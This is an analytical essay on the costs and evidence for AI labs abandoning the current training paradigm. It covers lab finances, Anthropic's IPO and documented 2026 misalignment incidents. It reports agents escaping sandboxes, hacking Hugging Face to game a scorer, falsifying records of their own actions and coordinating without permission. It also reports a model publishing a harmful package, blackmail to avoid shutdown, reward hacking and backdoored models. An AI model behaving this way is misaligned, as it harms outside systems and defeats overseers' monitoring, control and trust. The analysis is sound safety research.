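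But AI also speeds up work on the current method. Suppose a switch would take 24 months without AI help. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the switch takes 12 months, but rivals make as much progress in that time as they would have made in 24 months without AI. The lab saves on salaries but still falls just as far behind. If AI makes familiar work four times as fast and unfamiliar work only twice as fast, the switch still takes 12 months, but rivals make 48 months' worth of progress.

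AI may well help more with existing training methods than with Scientist AI. Coding agents have been trained on thousands of programs that train transformers, and they can run a short experiment to see whether a change lowers the loss. Scientist AI has few examples for them to copy and no finished algorithm. It is also harder to measure whether its probabilities are honest than whether a program runs faster. This gap should shrink as agents get better at original research, and it would shrink faster if LawZero published working code and tests for them to build on.

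The coding agents are a product of the method the lab would be leaving. If a lab switched because it feared its models had hidden goals, it would have a strong reason not to let those models build their replacement unsupervised. An agent could leave a subtle fault in the training code or the safety tests. Engineers could check the agents' work, but checking all of it would take much of the time the agents had saved. Staff who have spent years directing AI may also have less practice at writing and understanding such code themselves.

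A lab could come to depend on its agents as heavily as on its chips. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to have AI improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Rijo reports that the company amended the filing in November to warn that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. A Predictor that only estimated probabilities couldn't take over the work of improving AI by itself. A lab that retired its old models would lose most of its research workforce unless Bengio's agent turned out to be a good programmer.

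The lab could avoid this by selling the new models and keeping the old ones for internal use. That would be a practical way to manage the change, especially with a Predictor as a guardrail on the old agents. But powerful models that might have hidden goals would still be working inside the lab, with access to its code and its next models. Critics of the paradigm consider this one of the most dangerous places to use such models.

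AI agents could also make a return to rule-based systems a little more realistic, because they can write millions of lines of rules. But a program too long for anyone to read would lose much of its advantage over a trained network, unless the agents could prove that it met a specification people understood.

The table sets each of a lab's main assets against the four degrees of change.

| Asset | Change one technique | Change the objective | Change the architecture | Leave trained networks |
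|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fully useful | Almost fully useful | Useful if the new network relies on large matrix multiplications | Mostly a poor fit |
| Buildings and power | Fully useful | Fully useful | Fully useful | Useful, but perhaps larger than necessary |
| Cloud contracts | Same payments, useful capacity | Same payments, useful capacity | Same payments, capacity useful if the chips suit | Same payments, much of the capacity wasted |
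| Supplier financing | No change | Available if revenue holds up | Available if revenue holds up and the chips suit | Broadcom's notes no help with other machines |
| Training software | Small changes | New data tools and loss, most of the rest still useful | New low-level code for each chip | Little still useful |
| Finished model weights | Still useful | New training needed for Scientist AI's guarantees | Mostly lost | Lost |
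| Staff skills | Still useful | Most engineering skills still useful, much reinforcement learning work lost | Mostly useful, with some retraining | Mostly lost |
| AI coding agents | Fully useful | Useful if the lab can trust or check them | Useful if the lab can trust or check them | Useful for writing rules, if people can check the result |

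## Whether customers and investors would accept a weaker model

Most of a lab's machines and engineers would still be useful after a change of training objective, so the larger cost is probably the revenue the lab would lose by selling a weaker model. This alignment tax may matter more than anything the lab has already spent. Before its share sale, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of the money it had raised. Sacra, a private-company research firm, estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October 2026. If a safer model reduced that by 30%, Anthropic would lose $24 billion a year, and the loss would reach $10 billion in the first five months. It would continue until the new method caught up.

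### How easily customers could leave

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. According to Kahn, roughly 80% of it came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, less than its revenue in the second quarter.

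Anthropic has been offering businesses discounts if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A lab planning to change its training method would want to sign as many of these contracts as possible first, although careful customers might insist on a right to leave if the model got worse.

A lab can lose a lot of usage over a small drop in quality. Suppose one coding agent completes 90 of every 100 tasks and a safer one completes 80, and each failure takes $50 of an engineer's time to fix. Failures then cost the customer an average of $5 a task with the first agent and $10 with the second. A customer who pays $4 a task for the first agent would be worse off with the second even if it were free.

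Customers care less about quality when a weaker model can also do the job. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reports billing data from 70,000 businesses that use the payments company Ramp. In July, only 8% of their spending on Anthropic's models went to Claude Fable 5, the strongest on general sale, while 28% went to the older Opus 4.8. Many businesses are also trying to spend less on AI. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% said AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%.

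A somewhat weaker model might therefore keep many customers if it were cheap. But Scientist AI might not be cheap, and it would have to replace agents such as Claude Code, which writes software, and Claude Cowork, which does other office work.

### When customers couldn't get the best model

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its strongest models out of service. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export control powers. Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a "jailbreak",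 a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, but it disputed that the jailbreak they had found was serious.

The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 after a review. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives July 1 as the date both models returned, so customers went without them for 18 full days.

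The withdrawal had no visible effect on revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, up from $4.73 billion in the first. Its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available. Fable 5 accounted for 8% of Ramp customers' spending in July. If it would have earned the same share of Anthropic's revenue during those 18 days, its lost sales come to about $185 million at May's revenue rate, or 1.6% of the quarter's revenue. Some of that money probably went to Opus 4.8. The episode suggests that customers will put up with losing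 a new model for a few weeks if they can keep using a familiar one, but a change of training method might eventually require them to give up the familiar one too.

Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, starting in early April. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the company initially considered the model too dangerous to release and brought out Fable 5, the guarded version, two months later. During most of that time, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $47 billion, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Revenue might have grown faster without the delay. Using the same 8% share, two months of missed sales would come to about $500 million, though this is a rough guess. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is too recent to show up in its revenue figures.

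The third quarter was a better test of how customers respond to quality, because Anthropic seemed to fall behind its rivals. Mowshowitz describes a rough patch when people disliked several of the company's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% that quarter, from 144% the quarter before. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% between the start of July and late August, helped by its new GPT-5.6 model. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cautions that the two companies may not measure revenue in the same way. Customers seem to have moved towards the better product within weeks, although Fable's privacy terms, the summer season and Anthropic's larger size could explain some of the slowdown.

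Still, 47% in three months is very fast growth for a company in difficulty. In a market growing at that speed, a lab can lose a large part of its share without its revenue falling. If total demand grew by 47% in a quarter and a lab lost 30% of its share, its revenue would still rise by 3% (0.7 × 1.47 ≈ 1.03). A lab that expected an alignment tax would find it easier to bear while demand was growing this quickly.

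Smaller safety measures on Fable 5 have also lost Anthropic some goodwill. The company keeps customers' data for 30 days to help investigate jailbreaks, and said in June that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that led the system to pass about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the September release adjusted the safeguards again and added privacy protections for businesses.

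A model can raise fewer false alarms without becoming less safe, and a lab can reduce an alignment tax through ordinary engineering once it knows what annoys people. But Anthropic took less than three months to start loosening restrictions that customers disliked, and a lab couldn't adjust a whole training method that quickly.

### How long the money would last

A lab could live on its cash while it improved the safer model. Consider an invented lab about the size of Anthropic, with these assumptions:

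- Its revenue is $80 billion a year before the change, close to Anthropic's rate in October, and falls by the same percentage as usage.
- It must pay $70 billion a year for computing, whether or not it uses all of it. Anthropic owes about this much for the 12 months after September 2026.
- Salaries and everything else cost $10 billion a year. This figure is invented, and makes the lab break even before the change.
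- It has $200 billion in cash. Anthropic had about $147 billion in cash and credit before its share sale, which brought in most of another $81.3 billion.
- It raises no more money, cuts no costs and doesn't rent out spare chips. Usage drops at once and never recovers.

The number of years the lab can last is then:

years = cash ÷ (computing payments + other costs − revenue)

If the lab loses 30% of its usage, its revenue falls to $56 billion while its costs stay at $80 billion. It then loses $24 billion a year, so its cash lasts 8.3 years.

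But Anthropic's payments will soon rise to an average of about $117 billion a year, so the table includes two versions of the lab with these higher payments. Without the change, revenue would have stayed at $80 billion in the first version and grown to $127 billion in the second, enough to cover the higher costs.

| Usage lost | Payments of $70 billion, revenue of $80 billion before the loss | Payments of $117 billion, revenue of $80 billion before the loss | Payments of $117 billion, revenue of $127 billion before the loss |
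|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 years | 3.6 years | 15.7 years |
| 30% | 8.3 years | 2.8 years | 5.2 years |
| 60% | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 2.6 years |

At today's level of payments, the lab could lose 60% of its usage and still last four years, longer than the one to three years it would probably need to change methods. At the higher level of payments and with no growth, losing even 10% of its usage would exhaust its cash in under four years, though most of the damage would come from the lack of growth.

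The size of the cash reserve matters less than the gap between payments and revenue. The lab that loses 30% of its usage at the lower payments would survive for 8.3 years. Having 10% less cash would shorten that to 7.5 years, while 10% higher payments for computing would shorten it to 6.5 and 10% lower starting revenue to 6.8. The lab already knows most of its future payments from its contracts, but it can't know whether sales of the safer model would grow fast enough to cover them. That growth rate is probably the most important number in the calculation.

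These figures are generous in one respect, because the lab would have trouble well before its cash ran out. Labs pay their staff partly in shares. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but a profit of about $2.5 billion on an adjusted measure that excludes some costs, including staff shares. If a lab's share price halved, it would have to give its researchers twice as many shares, or more cash, to keep their pay the same.

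### What investors expect

Anthropic tells investors in the filing that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline over time. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company's $965 billion valuation in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct costs of providing the service. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 50% to 60% a year from October's level to reach that range.

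Investors are also paying for the plan to have AI improve AI, which a lab that gave up its agents would have to drop. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its models increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company also warns that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce flaws into future models.

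Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety, and reads its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as saying that it would slow down substantially only if the whole industry did. The company does warn in the filing that it won't always put profit first. The cover lists its legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly. The risk warnings take up about 94 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

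Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway, paying $83 each on November 19, when the company had expected to charge between $70 and $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering in history. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 that day, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows. That price valued the company at about $1.7 trillion, so its new shareholders are presumably counting on even more revenue than PitchBook calculated for a $965 billion valuation.

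Strong demand for the shares shows that investors will tolerate a safety mission and some frightening warnings. It doesn't show that they would accept a worse product, because the offering didn't require them to. They may also have treated the warnings as routine legal language. Public shareholders would have too few votes to reverse a change of training method, but they could sell their shares if it disappointed them.

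OpenAI has had a harder time raising money. In September, Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) gave safety as the company's priority. Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026) reported Altman saying that OpenAI wouldn't rush. By December, money seemed to be at least part of the reason for the delay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

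Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion it sought and had operating losses nearly 24 times Anthropic's. A company losing this much has to keep persuading investors to provide more money, so it would find it harder to survive a period with a weaker model. Anthropic is better able to take that risk than it was before November, and probably better able than OpenAI.

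### Whether safety could pay for itself

A safer model could also attract customers. Banks, hospitals and airlines lose a lot when software fails, and they must answer to regulators. In the coding example, the better agent saves $5 a task in engineers' time. But if it also caused $10,000 of damage once in every 1,000 tasks, perhaps by deleting a database, the damage would cost an average of $10 a task. Customers would then prefer a safer agent that never did this, even if it cost the same and failed twice as many tasks.

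Some regulated businesses already choose Anthropic. The company has announced a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services to build Claude products for finance, healthcare and government, and another with DXC, which supplies systems to banks and airlines. These deals are good evidence that such industries will buy AI from a lab with a reputation for care. But the models they're buying were made with the present training method, so the deals are poor evidence that they would pay extra for a different one.

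Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a mixed example. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a national security risk. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's plan to go public, reports that the company lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars in revenue were at risk. Anthropic still warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

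Yet Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. The essay attributes part of the company's appeal to the trust it earned by refusing. That may be true, but annualised revenue also grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, which would explain a large increase in valuation even if reputation had no effect.

The essay argues more broadly that customers and investors reward safety they can see and ignore restraint in how a lab trains its models. SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, with no apparent effect on Anthropic's valuation. A new training method might get more attention than a lower score, since the lab could advertise it. But customers would only notice the benefit if the new model caused fewer of the everyday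 accidents that cost them money.

Courts and insurers could make labs pay for the risk of a catastrophe, and the present training method might then become more expensive than a safer one. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the present method carries a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage and a safer method carries none. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue. But even if courts made the company pay for all the damage, its owners couldn't lose more than the company was worth. If it was worth $1.7 trillion, their expected loss would be only $17 billion a year. With annual revenue of $80 billion and unchanged costs, the safer method would be worth adopting for the owners if it reduced revenue by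 10% ($8 billion), but not if it reduced revenue by 30% ($24 billion).

Compulsory insurance could close this gap, because an insurer that covered all the damage would have to charge at least $100 billion a year for the present method. Almost any loss of revenue from abandoning the method would then cost less than insuring it. But insurers might refuse to sell the policy at any price. Until they or a government agreed to carry the risk, a law requiring full cover would be more like a ban on the present method than a price on it.

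## What evidence could justify the change

One model that lies, cheats or breaks into a computer is rarely enough reason for a lab to change its training method, because the lab may be able to correct that model and the next one with its existing method. The case for a new training objective depends on whether the existing method will keep producing such models despite serious efforts to stop it.

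### An example with two explanations

Suppose a lab is trying to explain its models' bad behaviour. The faults may be fixable with better training tasks, feedback and tests, or they may be inherent to the training method, which would then keep producing them, perhaps in new forms. The lab starts by giving "inherent" a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25 to 1. All the numbers here are invented.

One of the lab's models then breaks out of a test. If the faults are inherent to the training paradigm, the chance of at least one such incident that year was 96%. If they are fixable, the chance was still 80%, because labs make mistakes while they are learning. Since the two chances are so close, the incident barely changes the odds that the faults are inherent.

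The lab next tries three serious fixes. It aims each at a cause that researchers have identified, funds it properly, and tests it in ways unlike anything in the model's training. A fix like this fails 90% of the time if the faults are inherent and 30% of the time if they are fixable.

| Evidence so far | Multiply the odds by | Odds of "inherent" | Probability of "inherent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 20% |
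| One incident | 0.96 ÷ 0.80 = 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| One failed fix as well | 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Two failed fixes | 3 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Three failed fixes | 3 | 8.1 | 89% |

If the first fix had worked, the lab would have multiplied the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or one-seventh, and the probability would have dropped to 4%.

The failures count this much only if they are independent. If the lab checked all three fixes with the same faulty test, one mistake could explain every failure. Likewise, ten independent incidents would raise the probability from 20% to 61%, but ten models that cheat in the same way after similar training provide much less evidence.

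A lab also learns very little from an apparently successful fix if its model can recognise the test. Suppose that, even if the faults were inherent, the fix would appear to work 60% of the time instead of 10%, because the model would recognise the test and behave well. An apparent success would then lower the probability that the faults are inherent only from 23% to 20%.

### How sure the lab would have to be

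The lab doesn't need to be certain that the faults are inherent before it changes its method. Let p be the probability that they are, s the chance that the new method would avoid them, H the expected harm from staying with an inherently faulty method, and C the cost of changing. Changing is worthwhile if:

p × s × H > C

If H is $400 billion, s is 50% and C is $60 billion, p has to be above 30% to justify the change. The incident alone wouldn't justify it, but the incident and one failed fix would.

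A rival method that performed as well as the current one might reduce C to $10 billion, and p would then have to be only 5%. The lab would need far less evidence of danger to leave the current method, although the rival's success wouldn't itself show that the current method was dangerous. A trial of the new method would cost even less and would give the lab a better estimate of s.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the lab would bear only $80 billion of the $400 billion, changing would cost it $60 billion and save it at most $40 billion, so even proof that the faults were inherent would give it no financial reason to change.

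### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, and the models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. Agents escaped these environments, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

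Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale to the public.

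Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be beaten in the intended way. Agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they often described the attack as unethical and outside the task, but they joined it anyway. About 7% of the agents also faked some records of their own actions, though the investigators found only small trials of this.

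OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating for a higher score, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from other agents. Attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI also blames gaps in its safeguards. It wasn't running its monitors on these tests, and it found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

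The company changed both its safeguards and its training but kept the training objective. It isolated its test environments more strictly and began requiring monitoring for all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It expanded its use of graders that check how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping when the task is broken. It was also building exercises to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

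Both explanations predict an incident like this. If the faults are fixable, OpenAI rewarded cheating by accident and can stop doing so. If they are inherent, any score that people can write down will have loopholes, and more capable models will find more of them. The outside investigators confirmed what the agents did, but they can't determine which explanation is right. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it, so they rely on OpenAI's account of the cause. About a week after OpenAI first disclosed the attack, METR had called for companies to investigate the root causes of their most serious incidents, The Decoder reported.

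In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its advanced models for 11 days. A second escape so soon was a failure of containment, but it is weaker evidence about alignment training because models in development may not have finished that training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out.

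### Claude models that broke into outside systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In all four incidents, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise and mistakenly left it connected to the internet, while the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access.

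Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures and thought Claude had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew that explanation in September after a fuller assessment. It now blames recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would require it to stop.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software repository, and fifteen systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Researchers re-ran the model from several points in the record and added clearer signs that the systems were real. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

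Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but it did find a decision it now regrets. It had made two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which skipped these tasks. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable.

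Researchers later resumed training from a point midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, with more of these exercises. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the worst, fell from about 5.2 at that point to 2.8. The released model scored about 4.1.

The behaviour improved when researchers changed the training, which is good evidence that the fault is at least partly fixable. The case is also an example of a lab declining an alignment tax. Anthropic had a safer version but chose the one people preferred to use, partly because its tests were too weak to show how much safety it was giving up.

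Anthropic also changed both training and safeguards but, like OpenAI, kept the objective. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, built a monitor that can block escape attempts, and asked outside testers to confirm that exercises are solvable. It has since expanded its alignment exercises and says it won't accept the same compromise for more powerful models.

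### Whether serious fixes have worked

Anthropic's work on blackmail is probably the best-documented attempt at a serious fix. In 2025 tests using fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across the blackmail test and two similar ones.

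The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set on a different subject, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. The model trained on that set also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than models trained on imitations of the blackmail tests.

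The researchers think the original problem arose because safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered agents using tools. In situations the training didn't cover, the model relied on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about hostile AI. Bengio gives a similar account of where the danger comes from, but these researchers reduced it without replacing pretraining or reinforcement learning.

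Other faults have since appeared. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. The "inherent" explanation predicts new faults, but models also do far more than they did a year ago, so they have more ways to go wrong. A better measure is whether later models behave better in the same test.

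Anthropic's September assessment gives results for eight models in two simulated tests. One is a hacking exercise that a model can complete only by going outside its permitted scope. The other measures whether a model tries to leave its sandbox, the isolated environment it works in. The newer models rank towards the bottom.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
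|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts have fallen a great deal, which favours the view that the problem is fixable. Severely harmful actions have fallen since Mythos 5, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still do worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic cautions against ranking the models precisely, because the results depend on an automated tester that tries to provoke bad behaviour. In these tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

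Success on small models is less informative. Anthropic had AI agents search for ways to correct ten known alignment failures in small open models. The results were encouraging, but Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' methods produced improvements that did survive later reinforcement learning.

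### Experiments, trends with scale and theory

Researchers can learn more about what causes misalignment by deliberately training a misaligned model. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary models in the table never did. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce much more serious misbehaviour.

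OpenAI researchers call a model reward-seeking if it pursues whatever it thinks its grader rewards. They compare it to a medical system that also scores well in training for the wrong reason, because it learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of learning to recognise the disease.

Whether this evidence counts against the paradigm depends on whether labs can stop rewarding cheating. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026 and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including tasks that were broken or easy to cheat on. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, which money and time can fix. A harder problem appeared in February, when a model learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and Anthropic discarded three days of training. If models kept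 finding ways to exploit each new correction, the problem would be much more likely to be inherent to the paradigm.

A lab may also be able to limit the damage without removing every loophole. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on another Anthropic experiment, in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more generally. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, the wider misalignment almost disappeared. Anthropic already uses this technique to train Claude.

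Evidence that a fault gets worse with scale would be more worrying, because labs plan to keep making more capable models. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. But the researchers added the fault deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training creates one. A trend would be stronger evidence if it appeared across several sizes of normally trained models and continued after developers had tried to correct it.

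A mathematical proof could provide evidence before anyone built a dangerous model. Its assumptions would have to hold in real training, and its conclusion would have to apply to the networks that training produces. Existing results don't meet these requirements. The proof about reward tampering describes an ideal system, and LawZero's theorem concerns LawZero's own method, so neither shows that the current paradigm must fail.

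Scher and colleagues think developers' failure to solve easier problems, such as making models reliably resist jailbreaks, is already a warning. They argue that much tougher problems will appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. If they are right, successful fixes on today's models are weak evidence about later ones, and strong evidence could come too late to act on. This also makes their view hard to test. Anthropic partly agrees. It says current training can probably correct the faults behind its four incidents, but it calls robust alignment of extremely powerful models an unsolved problem.

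### When a lab can't show that its model is safe

Critics don't have to prove that a method is dangerous if the burden of proof is on the lab. The lab could try to meet that burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in other industries write safety cases before operating hazardous equipment. A lab might argue that its model can't do serious damage, or that monitors would stop it from doing so, and support each step of the argument with tests.

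Anthropic's risk reports take roughly this form. METR (2026) reviewed the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic later discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The public model was a later version with more safeguards, so METR's observation was still correct. But nobody had found the January incident when METR wrote its review, which shows that a lack of known incidents can be weak evidence.

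Reviewers can agree about the overall risk but disagree about the warning signs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The reviewers' access matters too. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR had much wider access for the later review of automated R&D.

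A lab that can't produce a convincing safety case has a good reason not to deploy the model, but not necessarily a reason to change its training method. The science of risk assessment is immature, so a lab might fail to make the case even if its model were safe. Lifland thinks this makes contested judgements unavoidable, and his group currently opposes tying a slowdown to safety cases. A Scientist AI would also need a safety case. The strongest argument for changing would be that several well-funded attempts to write a safety case for the current method had failed at the same step, and that the new method could get past it.

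### What the labs have committed to

No frontier lab appears to have said publicly what finding would make it change its training method. Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic concluded that safe AI was impossible, but he named no test or threshold. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will investigate and disclose misbehaviour, and came with six reports. Disclosure gives outsiders evidence to judge, but it doesn't commit the company to a response.

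Labs can set precise standards for smaller decisions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it applies only to a single piece of work.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Both statements support slowing down. Neither researcher said that the lack of a plan would justify trying a different training objective, or what would justify it.

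A useful commitment would specify the fault, the test, the deadline and the response. For instance, a lab could promise to move a fifth of its research computing to a different training objective if two more generations of models, after targeted training, still took severely harmful actions in more than 5% of runs. Outsiders would design the test and keep it secret. Replacing the lab's main models would require stronger evidence, including results from training with the new objective.

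### False alarms and excuses

A lab that left a sound method by mistake would lose much of what it knew about its models' faults. It might also give up on a fix too early. The first remedy for blackmail barely worked, and in the invented example a failure like that would have raised the probability that the fault was inherent from 23% to 47%. But a better version of the same idea then solved most of the blackmail problem.

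Explaining away a true alarm could be much worse, and several smaller mistakes of this kind happened in 2026. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant it was. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false positives. Anthropic's first account of its incidents was also more reassuring than its second. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, and that every lab should act as if it had happened to them.

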